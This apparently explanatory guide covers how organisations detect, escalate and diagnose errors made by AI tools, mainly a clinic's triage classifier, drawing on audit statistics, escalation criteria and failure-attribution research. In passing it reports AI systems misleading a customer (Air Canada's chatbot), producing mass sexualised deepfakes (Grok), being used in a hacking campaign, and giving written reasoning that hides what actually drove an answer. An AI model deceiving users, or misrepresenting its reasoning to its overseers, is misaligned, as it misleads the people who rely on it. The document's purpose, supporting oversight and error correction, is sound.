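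An operator can't work all this out for each message. The clinic would do the arithmetic for each type of message when it writes its triggers, and give the operator only the result.

### The rules for a colonoscopy chatbot

A clinical trial planned at a hospital in Kuala Lumpur has unusually specific triggers for escalating errors. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* (Mohammad Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a ChatGPT-based chatbot to explain to 48 patients how to clear their bowels before a colonoscopy, while another 48 would get the usual counselling. Each week, trained clinicians would read a random 10% of the chatbot sessions and sort any errors into three classes.

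| Class | What counts | Trigger | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Advice that could cause direct physical harm, such as a wrong interval between laxative doses, or telling a patient to stop an essential medicine without context | One instance | Suspends the affected module at once; the safety officer and the data monitoring committee review it urgently |
| Major | Wrong or misleading advice that could make the bowel preparation materially worse, such as laxative timing that is off by more than six hours | 1% or more of audited sessions in a rolling two-week window | Carries out a root cause analysis, corrects the chatbot's prompts or content, and audits 25% of sessions until the rate is back below the limit |
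| Minor | Ambiguous wording, style or formatting | More than 5% of audited sessions in two reviews in a row | Refines the content and monitors it more closely |

Under the rules, a critical error is escalated on severity alone. It only has to be one that could harm a patient, so nobody has to wait for harm to occur. Major errors are escalated when they reach a set rate. Minor errors are escalated only when their rate is high twice in a row, so one bad week of clumsy wording doesn't take up anyone's time. Clinicians classify the errors, so operators don't have to judge whether a dosing interval is dangerous. The data monitoring committee consists of a colorectal surgeon and an independent statistician, so urgent reviews reach people with relevant expertise.

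Other routes cover the sessions that nobody audits. Patients can flag a confusing or incorrect answer, software checks the logs for repeated errors, and staff take over when the chatbot can't answer safely. Without these routes, the rule about critical errors would apply mainly to the tenth of sessions that a clinician reads.

This is a protocol, so it describes what the team intended to do and provides no evidence that the triggers fired when they should have or made anyone safer. The team expected results by December 2025, but none seem to have appeared.

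### What a small audit can miss

A 1% limit only works if the audit is large enough to detect a 1% error rate. If 1% of all sessions contain a major error and clinicians audit 20 sessions, the chance that they find no major errors is 0.99^20, or about 82%. In that case, the trigger would not fire.

Lonkar gives a formula for the minimum number of sessions to audit, log(α) / log(1 − η), where η is the error-rate limit and α is the chance the organisation will accept of finding no errors when the true rate is at that limit. With α at 5%, a 1% limit requires 299 sessions, and a limit of one in a thousand requires about 2,995. A clean audit of 20 sessions proves little, because at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

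The colonoscopy trial is smaller than either of these examples. It has 48 chatbot patients with one session each, so reading 10% of sessions would cover about five. Even if clinicians read all 48, they would have a 62% chance of finding no major error at a true rate of 1%. With fewer than 100 audited sessions, a limit of "1% or more" also means "any major error", since a single error in 20 sessions is a rate of 5%.

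A small audit can still find a common major error. If one session in ten contained one, a sample of 20 sessions would have an 88% chance of including at least one. The trial's chatbot also gives its dosing instructions from fixed templates, so a wrong interval in a template should appear in every session that uses it, and the first audit should find it. The figure of 300 applies to errors that occur independently, such as a bad answer to an unusual question.

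Auditing more sessions doesn't make a rate trigger certain to fire either. In an audit of 300 sessions, it takes three errors to reach a 1% limit. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the clinicians will find three or more only about 58% of the time.

The clinic faces a similar problem with its refill queue. Suppose it receives 300 refill requests a week and a nurse audits 10% of them. She would need ten weeks to read 300. In a two-week window like the trial's, she would read only 60, and if 1% of all requests contained a hidden symptom, there would be a more than 50% chance that she found none of those requests. The clinic could audit a larger share, but for rare and dangerous errors it also needs triggers that don't depend on a sample, such as a list of symptoms that always require escalation.

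### How escalation rules miss errors

Triggers can also fail because of how people write them. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding when an AI incident in one country should bring in others, then tested them on incidents that had already happened. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight. These ask:

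- whether AI was a cause of the incident;
- whether the incident is in scope;
- whether it is one of a few types that always escalate, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- whether it belongs to a wider pattern;
- whether the harm is severe enough;
- whether countries need to work together to contain its spread;
- whether permanent damage in one country affects others;
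- whether a near miss has exposed a danger elsewhere.

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: escalate, send an alert, or discard. Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and a flood of sexualised deepfakes from xAI's Grok. Two led to an alert. In one, security researchers had found an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents before anyone was known to have abused it. The other three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

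The test is about international response, so its results are of little help in deciding what a clinic should escalate. The researchers also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Their account is inconsistent in places. They say in one passage that the deepfake case escalated because of the total severity of the harm, and in another that severity didn't reach the threshold and the case escalated because the harm spread across borders. They also discard a case of military targeting as out of scope, although their published criteria exclude no field. Four faults they found in the design of escalation rules are more useful, because a clinic or a bank could easily make the same mistakes.

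One fault in a trigger is requiring confirmed harm, as most of those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do, because whoever sees the danger often can't see the harm. OpenAI closed a user's account because of violent activity but didn't alert the police, because the case fell short of its own threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In the refill case, the operator can see the label and the emergency department may see the patient, but neither sees both, so a rule that requires confirmed harm would make the operator wait for information that goes to someone else.

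Rules can also fail when they are applied to each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image had been rated on its own, thousands would have been classed as moderate problems and none as serious.

Some thresholds use terms that nobody can check quickly. The researchers' example is the EU's reference to infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Before reporting anything, someone would have to work out which laws apply and what infringes them. "Escalate clinically significant errors" would be just as hard for the clinic's operator to apply. The researchers recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on real cases. The clinic could replace "clinically significant" with the list of symptoms, then check the list against last year's refill messages to see which ones match.

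The last mistake is treating a continuing condition as an event with a clear start and end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that escalates whenever such harm exists will fire constantly, and people will learn to ignore it. But without any trigger, nobody would notice if the figure doubled.

### Grouping errors by shared cause

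Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause, including near misses, and rating the harm of the whole group, so that small incidents aren't missed because each is judged alone. The cause can be technical, such as the same model, dataset or software component. It can be a shared context, when different systems are used in the same way or with the same kinds of people. Or it can be a shared capability, when different models independently show the same behaviour, such as inventing facts. They suggest looking back about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a shared context and 90 for a shared capability, because a pattern that spans several companies takes longer to appear. EU rules for financial firms already add up related computer incidents in a similar way.

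Suppose that in one month, nurses at three clinics in the same hospital group each find a message that mentions a symptom but was labeled a refill request. Each nurse phones the patient and corrects the label. Nobody was harmed, so none of the cases would reach a severity trigger. But the clinics use the same classifier, so under the grouping rule these are three known instances of one error, and a recurrence trigger set at three would send it to a specialist. The specialist would then ask why the classifier files symptoms as refills and how many such messages nobody has found.

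An operator who can't diagnose an error can't say what caused it, but can group errors by what the log shows: the same classifier, the same original label and the same correction. For example, the operator can count the messages changed from "refill" to "clinical" without knowing why they were mislabeled. Some groups will contain errors with different causes. Two messages might share a cause while a third went wrong because the software cut off its last paragraph. The specialist can separate them later, and a false group adds one review.

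The clinics can't identify every shared cause themselves. If another hospital's AI, built on a different model, also reads the request for tablets and overlooks the symptom, the shared cause is a gap in capability, but neither hospital would know about the other's cases. The researchers think a single company can reliably match only technical causes when an incident first comes in, and that finding wider patterns requires a central body with data from many providers.

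### Watching for an abnormal change

For harms that never stop completely, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which escalates when a rate changes abnormally rather than whenever errors exist. Financial firms handle fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses go outside a set range. The method requires first agreeing on what to count, then measuring it continuously, and only then setting the tolerance. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both publish figures on troubling conversations, but they define and measure the harm differently, so a common limit would make no sense yet.

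The clinic could count the refill labels that a nurse changes to "clinical" because of a symptom, leaving out corrections made for other reasons. Suppose the group's clinics receive 1,000 refill requests a week and nurses normally make ten such corrections. If corrections occur independently and the AI hasn't changed, chance alone will produce 15 or more in about one week in twelve, so a limit of 15 would cause around four false alarms a year. A limit of 20 would cause one only about every five and a half years. If an update doubled the true average to 20, corrections would still reach that limit in about half of all weeks, so the clinics would usually know within two weeks.

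The weak point is the starting figure of ten corrections a week. That is how many the nurses happened to make when the counting began, and it may include errors from a fault that has been there since the AI went live. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed tolerances, AI developers set their own baselines by default, and the same could happen at the clinic if the operator just enters last month's average. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to review the ten corrected messages and a sample of uncorrected ones, and the policy tier has to decide whether that level of error is acceptable.

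An unusual drop in corrections should also trigger escalation, because the log records only the errors that nurses catch. If corrections drop from ten a week to two, the AI may have improved, or the nurses may have begun to trust the label and stopped reading to the end of the message.

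## What can the operator fix, and when should an error go straight to a specialist?

When a nurse reports an odd label, the report usually reaches the operator first. The operator can stop a faulty function, save the evidence and repair a technical cause without knowing any medicine or law. But the operator may also try to fix an error that only looks technical, and close the case before a specialist has seen it.

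The work goes best in a fixed order: contain the error, save the evidence, reproduce the error, look for a technical cause, apply a reversible fix, test it on past cases, and then close the case or hand it over. If someone may be at risk, the operator tells a specialist at the start and does the rest in parallel. In the refill case, a nurse should phone the patient before anyone opens a log.

### Containing the error and saving the evidence

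Containing an error means keeping it from reaching more people while its cause is unknown. The clinic's operator could send refill requests to a person and let the AI keep filing scheduling requests. Switching off every label would be simpler but also dangerous, because the breathless patient's message would then wait in one long queue with the insurance forms. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow before a tool goes live and naming the people responsible for carrying out such measures. Without that plan, an operator who notices a problem in the evening may leave the AI running until someone with authority comes in.

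The operator should save the evidence before changing anything, since a new prompt or an automatic update can make the error impossible to repeat.

| What to save | At the clinic | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message as the patient sent it, and as the AI received it | The software cut off her last paragraph |
| Output | The label, the AI's stated confidence and the time | The AI chose "clinical", but the message went to the wrong queue |
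| Model version | The version number and the date of the last update | The errors began with an update |
| Prompt and settings | The AI's instructions and its list of categories | Somebody reworded a category |
| Retrieved documents | The triage policy that the AI looked up | The policy was out of date |
| What the user did | The nurse changed the label and phoned the patient | How long the wrong label stood, and who relied on it |

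Retrieved documents are easy to forget when saving the evidence of an error. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test fault in which an AI agent that handles payments reads an outdated procedure file. The file allows the standard route for invoices under $50,000, but the current limit is $25,000, so a $45,000 invoice skips the procurement department. Someone who had saved only the invoice and the result would probably blame the model, and the outdated limit would stay in the file.

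Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a fuller record helps in locating an error. They collected 220 failed runs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Experts marked the step at which each run went wrong, and a language model then tried to find the same step. It succeeded in 17% of runs when it could read only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had the inputs, prompts and system configuration. Leaving out just the inputs lowered the success rate to 19%, while leaving out just the configuration lowered it to 23%, so if the clinic can't store everything, the full message is probably the first thing to keep. The tasks were web research and programming, so the percentages are weak evidence about patient messages.

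People also need the inputs to diagnose a failure. Chen and colleagues reviewed 184 failures from an older collection that recorded only outputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of them.

### Reproducing the error and looking for a technical cause

The operator next runs the same message through a test copy of the system with the same version and settings. A language model can give different answers to the same message, so one correct label proves little. If the AI mislabels the message in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that all five of five runs will look fine. The operator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. An operator who doesn't see the error should record the number of runs, because failing to reproduce it in two attempts is weak evidence.

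If the error recurs, changing one thing at a time can narrow down the cause. The operator might move the sentence about breathlessness to the top of the message. If the label then changes to "clinical", the software may be cutting off long messages, or the model may be giving too little weight to what comes last. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with their agents, using a tool that re-ran the system from a suspect step with a different input. This took a good deal of extra work and only raised the share of faulty steps the tool found from 30% to 33%.

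An operator can use logs to check for most of the technical causes. They can check whether the whole message arrived, whether the label "clinical" leads to the nurses' queue, whether the AI ran out of time and the software filled in a default label, and whether the vendor updated the model last week. These checks don't require clinical knowledge, such as what breathlessness means. If they find no fault and the AI still chose "refill" after reading the full message, the remaining question is clinical and the operator should hand the case to a specialist.

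A clinical question can remain even after the operator finds a technical cause. If the software has been cutting off long messages since March, the operator can repair it in minutes, but somebody with clinical knowledge still has to find out what the missing paragraphs said.

### Real fixes and fixes that hide the error

A reasonable rule is to let operators make a change alone if it restores something the organisation has already approved and they can undo it quickly. If choosing the change means deciding which label is right, a specialist should choose it.

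| The operator may do this alone | This looks similar but needs a specialist |
|---|---|
| Go back to the previous model version | Choose between two versions that treat symptoms differently |
| Repair a field that cuts off long messages | Have the AI shorten long messages before it labels them |
| Correct a rule that sends "clinical" messages to the refill queue | Decide which symptoms make a refill request clinical |
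| Replace an outdated policy file with the approved one | Rewrite the policy in the AI's prompt |
| Send one category of message to people until the cause is known | Adjust the confidence limit until the complaints stop |

Adding a keyword is the most tempting false fix. Suppose the operator adds "breathless" to a filter that sends messages to a nurse. The original message now goes to the right place, so the fix appears to work. But a patient who writes that she can't catch her breath still ends up in the refill queue, and one who writes that she is no longer breathless on her new tablets goes to the nurse. The filter also removes the most obvious misrouted messages from the refill queue, so nurses there will correct fewer labels and a trigger that counts corrections will take longer to fire. The bank's operator could make the same mistake by adding the word "fraud", which wouldn't catch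 a message from a customer who only says they don't recognise a charge.

The list of symptoms that always go to a nurse is also a word list, but it comes from a specialist, who has some idea of what it leaves out.

Before a fix goes live, the operator should test it on past messages, including ones the AI labeled correctly, because a change that corrects one kind of label can make another kind wrong. The operator can see which labels changed without knowing which are right. Suppose the operator reruns a month of refill requests, 4,000 messages, and 60 labels change. A nurse can read those 60 messages in about two hours. If ten of them are newly filed as refills although they mention a worrying symptom, the fix has replaced one error with another. Joyce and colleagues note that changes to a tool may call for a new review, so the operator should also tell whoever approved the AI about the fix.

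The operator can close the case after finding a technical cause, confirming that the error is gone, and checking that no trigger fired and no clinical question remains. Otherwise, the operator sends the case to the specialist with the evidence, a note of what they tried, and a specific question, such as "Should this message have gone to the refill queue?"

### What organisations report doing

Outsiders rarely see this kind of work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what happens after AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries from three public databases, using one news article for each. A language model extracted any response the article reported, then sorted the responses into types. The model found no response to an AI incident in 2,803 cases, and the researchers classified 6,893 of the rest. An entry can have several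 types of response, and the ranges below give the lowest and highest figures among the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or financial or market measures | 13–16% |
| Training, or support for the people affected | 11–17% |
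| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

These figures reflect news coverage more than practice. News outlets report lawsuits but not corrected routing rules, so the legal share is probably too high and internal repairs are mostly missing. The share for denial is probably too low, because a company that says nothing seldom gets an article. Some of the responses were only promises, and one incident can count more than once because the three databases overlap. The extraction was fairly good, with 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source in a check of 100 articles. But the researchers didn't measure whether any response worked, so an operator can't use the table to choose one.

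One of their cases shows why a technical fix may not be enough. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A representative admitted that the chatbot had been misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$812. An operator could update the chatbot, but whether the airline owed the customer money was a legal question that no update could settle.

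### Can software find the faulty step?

Operators would need less help if software could trace an error to its source. Researchers have worked on this for AI agents, where it can be hard to see which of many steps went wrong. For example, the clinic might replace its classifier with two agents, one that summarises each message and one that files it by the summary. If the first agent left the breathlessness out of its summary, the second could sensibly label the message "refill", and the mistake would be in the summary rather than the filing.

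In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the problem and built the first test for it, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The goal is to find each failure's "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Automatic methods identified the agent at fault at best 53.5% of the time, and the step where the error occurred at best 14.2% of the time.

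Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and then to trace the error back along that map. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to recognise faulty steps from a larger model's internal activity. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method, comparing the words in each step. The table gives the share of failures for which each method picked exactly the right step.

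| Method | Who&When | Natural failures with full records | Errors planted by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 53% | not tested | 80% |
| Jin and colleagues | 42% | 27–36% | 91% |
| Duan and colleagues | 37% | 27% | 91% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used somewhat different subsets and two of the methods learned from labelled failures. The columns differ far more than the rows do, and an operator should pay attention to the middle two. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain why planted errors are so much easier to find. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier picked the faulty step every time while looking at each step separately. It could not compare steps, so it must have identified the planted errors from their wording alone. Language models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31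 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added harmless text after the planted error.

A better model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), accuracy didn't rise consistently with model size, and on long runs commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller ones. When Deng and colleagues gave a 2026 model the whole record at once and asked for the faulty step, as Zhang's team had done, it was right 18% of the time. With the tracing method from Deng's team, the same model reached 53%. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may be more accurate.

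Long records contain many mistakes that don't matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every error in 50 failed runs. They counted 381 errors, but only one per run was decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. An operator who finds a mistake in a log may well have found one that wasn't decisive. The team's method identified the decisive step in 53% of tool-use and customer-service tasks and 24% of long programming runs. On the tool-use and customer-service tasks, simply asking Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well.

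These tools may still help make a shortlist. On Duan and colleagues' version of Who&When, where records averaged about nine steps, the correct step was among the top three candidates 78% of the time. Picking three steps at random would have included it 35% of the time.

A more basic difficulty with these errors is that the operator doesn't know the correct answer, which in the case of the refill message requires a nurse. Chen and colleagues' tool found 30% of faulty steps when it was given the correct final answer and 26% when it wasn't. The refill error is also silent, meaning that it doesn't make a test fail. *DataTrace* (2026), which tested AI agents on tracing faults through data systems, found silent changes in the data harder to trace than faults that made a test fail. The agents noticed the changes but had no failed test to confirm which one was the cause.

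Researchers also disagree about which step is at fault. Suppose the clinic adds a third agent to check the labels, and it lets "refill" through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the original mistake is the faulty step. Chen and colleagues would assign the fault to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Somebody has to decide whether to repair the summary or the check, and they can't make that decision from an accuracy score.

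### Should every error pass through the operator first?

The main argument for tiers is that specialists are scarce. Suppose one specialist can handle 20 cases a day, and that cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and wait their turn. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in days, is

1 / (20 − arrivals per day)

At 16 arrivals a day, this is a quarter of a day, or two hours of an eight-hour day. At 19 arrivals, it is a full day, and the average number of open cases rises from 4 to 19. At 20 or more, the specialist never catches up. Operators who deal with broken routing rules and duplicate reports therefore shorten the wait for patients whose cases do need a nurse.

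Preparing the evidence helps for the same reason. The specialist can handle 20 cases a day at 24 minutes each. If a good evidence file cut this to 15 minutes, she could handle 32, and with 19 arriving a day, the average time a case takes, including the wait, would drop from a working day to about 37 minutes. The 15 minutes is a guess, but any saving would shorten the average, and small savings matter most when she is near capacity.

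The argument against tiers is that operators will close some cases they don't understand. Suppose a large hospital group gets 200 reports of AI errors a day and its operators close 180 of them. If 3% of the closed cases were clinical, clinicians would never see 5.4 clinical cases a day, or 27 in a working week. Nobody would know this unless a specialist reread some of the closed cases. If she reread ten a day, she would find a clinical one about every three days.

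Sending every report straight to specialists would avoid this loss, but if each specialist can handle 20 cases a day, 200 reports a day would fully occupy ten of them, so the group would need at least eleven. Even if operators handled reports first, the 20 cases they passed on would be too many for one specialist. With two specialists sharing the queue, the average time would be about half an hour.

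The cost rule for triggers also applies to rereading closed cases. At a 3% chance of error, with the same $40 review and 60% catch rate as before, rereading is worthwhile if a missed error would cost more than about $2,200. A misspelt greeting would cost far less than that, and an unnoticed sign of heart failure far more. This suggests sorting reports by subject before estimating how likely they are to be clinical.

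A fast lane lets the most serious reports go straight to a specialist with little delay to other cases. Suppose two of the 19 daily cases in the earlier single-specialist example are urgent. If the specialist finishes the case in hand and then always takes an urgent one next, the urgent cases take about 50 minutes on average instead of a full day, and the other 17 take 1.1 days instead of 1. The delay to other cases stays small provided that few cases use the fast lane and somebody can tell which ones should. The operator can do this sorting with the list of subjects that are always escalated.

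If a specialist screens reports at intake, the operator doesn't have to sort them. A nurse would look briefly at every report and decide who should handle it, without diagnosing anything. At two minutes each, 200 reports would take her six hours and 40 minutes, so this is nearly a full-time job, and a tiring one. Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems already require a member of the governance staff or an AI expert to review every patient-safety report that may involve a clinical AI tool, and that Duke Health has a clinical reviewer for such reports. They don't say how many errors these reviews catch that operators would have missed. The reviews also cover only reports in which somebody suspected the AI.

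Technical-support teams sometimes use another arrangement, called swarming, in which the first person to take a case keeps it until it is solved and calls in experts as needed, instead of passing it up to the next tier. At the clinic, the operator and a nurse would look at the refill message together. The operator could show her what the AI received, she could say at once that the label was wrong, and neither would have to write an explanation for the other. The operator would also learn something about symptoms. Swarming seems best suited to errors that are partly technical and partly clinical, such as the cut-off messages.

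Swarming does take up two people's time, and a nurse called into five cases a day may lose more time to interruptions than she would to a queue. It also doesn't help if the operator sees nothing wrong with the label and so never calls her. And since the case stays with the operator, the clinic would need a rule that the nurse decides clinical questions. In technical support, the experts who join a case are usually other engineers, so good results there wouldn't show that swarming works across professions.

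A mixture of these approaches looks better than any one alone. Reports that match the list go straight to the specialist, and the operator contains the error and collects evidence while the specialist works on the diagnosis. All other reports start with the operator, who has a fixed time, perhaps two hours, to find a technical cause. If the operator hasn't found one by then, the case goes to the specialist, whether or not the operator thinks it is serious. A specialist also rereads a sample of the cases that operators closed, and if she keeps finding the same kind of clinical error, she adds it to the list.

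## How does a specialist diagnose an AI error, and how far can the diagnosis be trusted?

A nurse may need only a minute to see that "refill" was the wrong label for the breathless patient's message, but finding out why the AI chose it takes longer. A weak model, a badly written instruction and a tool bought for a different job can all produce the same wrong label, and each needs a different repair. Hospitals call a structured inquiry into an error's underlying causes a root cause analysis.

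### Duke Health's process

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, Economou said at the event that Healthcare Innovation covered. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom is Economou, describe how Duke reviews a safety event that may involve one of them:

1. Someone reports the event in Duke's ordinary safety reporting system and ticks the AI flag. This is usually a person who uses the tool or who works in patient relations.
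2. An AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's normal review of the event.
3. They look for the root cause together with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, the two people accountable for its deployment.
4. The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, the root cause, the steps taken and the potential for harm. The record covers events where someone prevented the harm or none occurred.
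5. The two owners carry out the fix.
6. If the event is severe, the team escalates it to the leaders of AI governance.

At the clinic, the clinical owner might be the manager of the triage nurses, and the model owner might be the analyst who wrote the AI's instructions. They know the tool best, but each may prefer an explanation in which their own part is not at fault. Economou said that Duke's reviewers work with the owners on the root cause analysis "but then make their own determination."

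The records also feed dashboards that show how often problems occur by tool, location and severity, which should make it easier to group errors that share a cause.

Duke escalates severe events "as needed" and "in a timely fashion", but the white paper gives no deadline and doesn't define "severe", so a clinic that copied this process would have to decide both for itself. The white paper also gives no results, so nobody outside Duke can tell how often the reviews find the right cause or whether the same errors come back.

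The process also depends on someone ticking the flag. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, proposes a check that needs no flag. Whenever a patient is harmed because something wasn't done, the hospital would find out whether an AI system was active at the time. If the breathless patient ended up in hospital, this check would lead reviewers back to the label on her message.

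### What the specialist writes down

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such reviews, borrowed from the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons discuss a case that went badly to learn from it without blaming anyone. Reviewers would describe each AI error in four linked parts: the condition that exposed the weakness, the way the AI or the workflow around it created the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action.

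Two of the five sample cases are refill requests. In one, the label on a patient's pill bottle from elsewhere lists methotrexate as a daily medication, and the AI accepts this. The drug is often prescribed weekly, and taking a weekly dose every day can be fatal. In the other, the AI supports a refill of a contraceptive that contains oestrogen, although the patient has had an unexplained blood clot. The corrective actions include an automatic check of how often the patient takes methotrexate and a required review of any clot history before a contraceptive refill.

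The most useful field on their form is the "expected safe output", which is what the AI should have produced. An operator can fill in most of the other fields, but this one requires a clinician. The clinician also has to be specific when filling it in, because "the label was wrong" could mean that the message belonged in the nurses' queue for the next day, or that somebody should have phoned the patient within the hour.

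If the logs are gone or the vendor won't name the model version, reviewers can still use the form. They classify what they can and list the missing information as a weakness that somebody has to fix.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) lists what a report should contain if others are to learn from it. The operator's evidence file already contains several of these items, such as the version, the input, the output and what the user did. The specialist tier has to supply or check the rest.

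| Item | What it might say in the refill case |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Sorting messages into queues, not judging urgency |
| Setting | Primary care clinic, weekday portal messages |
| What happened next | A nurse read the message two days later and phoned the patient |
| Severity | No lasting harm, but the delay could have put her in hospital |
| Who else is at risk | Patients who mention a symptom while asking for something else |
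| Corrective action | To be decided after the diagnosis |
| Recurrence | Two similar messages in the past month |
| Exposure | About 1,000 refill requests a week across the group |

Exposure is the number of chances the error had to occur, which turns a count of errors into a rate.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin want reports to trace an error from its origin, through the AI's output and the user's response, to the care the patient received and any harm. Even a correct output can cause harm, for instance by sending a clinic more referrals than it can handle, and a wrong one may never affect care. They cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI to support clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, but only 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A report that stopped at the AI's output would have counted 115 events and missed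 that many of the recommendations never reached the notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Nobody has yet tested the proposed form of reporting in practice.

### Separating the possible causes

Six kinds of cause could lie behind the refill label.

| Cause | How it could produce the label | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The AI reads the message but not the patient's record | The label changes when someone adds the record |
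| Outdated knowledge | The AI consults a triage policy that the clinic has since replaced | The label changes with the current policy |
| Faulty reasoning | The AI reads about the symptoms but stops at the request for tablets | The AI labels the symptoms correctly when they stand alone |
| Wrong threshold | The AI puts the chance of "clinical" at 40%, and the clinic's cut-off is 50% | The score sits just below the cut-off |
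| Workflow fault | The software allows only one label per message | No available label would have been right |
| Misuse | The clinic uses a tool made for administrative sorting to decide who hears from a nurse | The vendor's documents don't cover this use |

Psychologists call it "search satisficing" when a doctor finds one problem and stops looking for others. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI models. It covers 1,008 evaluations of reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its answer. Reviewers found errors in 89 of them, most commonly search satisficing, closing the question too early and clinging to a first impression. Invented facts were rare. The share of traces with errors ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst.

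Reading the trace or asking the AI why it chose "refill" can suggest a cause but can't confirm one. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' written reasoning justified answers that depended on information the reasoning never mentioned. If the AI explains that the patient "did not describe an emergency", that explanation is a hypothesis the specialist still has to test.

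An error can also have several causes at once. Mui and colleagues warn against treating blame as a choice between the AI and the clinician, since risk often arises from how the model, the user, the workflow and the organisation's safeguards interact. For example, a low-quality model may do no damage in a clinic where nurses read every refill request to the end.

### Diagnosing the refill message

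The specialist considers the clinical question before testing the software. A weakened heart can't keep up with the blood returning to it, so pressure builds in the veins and fluid leaks into the tissues. During the day, gravity draws this fluid to the ankles. When the patient lies down, some of it returns to her bloodstream, the heart can't clear the extra volume, and fluid collects in the lungs. Swollen ankles and breathlessness when lying down therefore suggest worsening heart failure.

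Neither symptom proves it, because kidney and liver disease also cause swelling, and lung disease can also make it hard to breathe lying flat. But the combination is worrying enough that the nurse should act before she knows the cause.

The nurse would then look up which tablets the patient has run out of. If they are diuretics, which help the body get rid of fluid, missing them may be causing her symptoms, and the patient needs both the tablets and an examination. If they are anti-inflammatory painkillers or the diabetes drug pioglitazone, they can make the body hold on to fluid, and a refill could make her worse. If they are for hay fever, the request and the symptoms may be unrelated. Without the patient's list of medicines, the AI couldn't determine from her message whether she needed a fast refill or none.

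The annotation rules in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* usually give lower urgency to symptoms that are stable and expected for a known condition. When context is missing, they call for the safest reasonable label and, where appropriate, a flag for insufficient information. This patient doesn't say whether her breathlessness is new, so she gets the safer label until somebody asks her. On the scale in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, the nurse would be choosing between emergency care, a same-day visit and a visit within three days. The expected safe output would be "clinical, same day", with an immediate call to find out whether it is an emergency.

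Next come the reruns. The specialist decides what to change in the message, and the operator runs each version through a test copy of the system. Suppose they run each version 20 times and get these results, which are as invented as the case itself:

| Version | "Refill" | "Clinical" |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 20 | 0 |
| Symptoms only, with no request for tablets | 0 | 20 |
| Original, plus her diagnosis and list of medicines | 18 | 2 |
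| Original, with "label by the most serious content" in place of "label by the main request" | 1 | 19 |
| A refill request that mentions a mild headache, with the new instruction | 17 | 3 |

The AI labels the symptoms correctly when they stand alone, so it can recognise them. Adding the record hardly changes the label, so missing information isn't the main cause. Changing one line of the AI's instructions does change the label. The original instruction was to label each message by its main request, and the patient's main request was for tablets. The AI did what the clinic had asked, and a better model might have followed the instruction even more faithfully.

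The headache message is a control. If the new instruction had also made every message about a mild headache count as clinical, the nurses' queue would soon have filled up.

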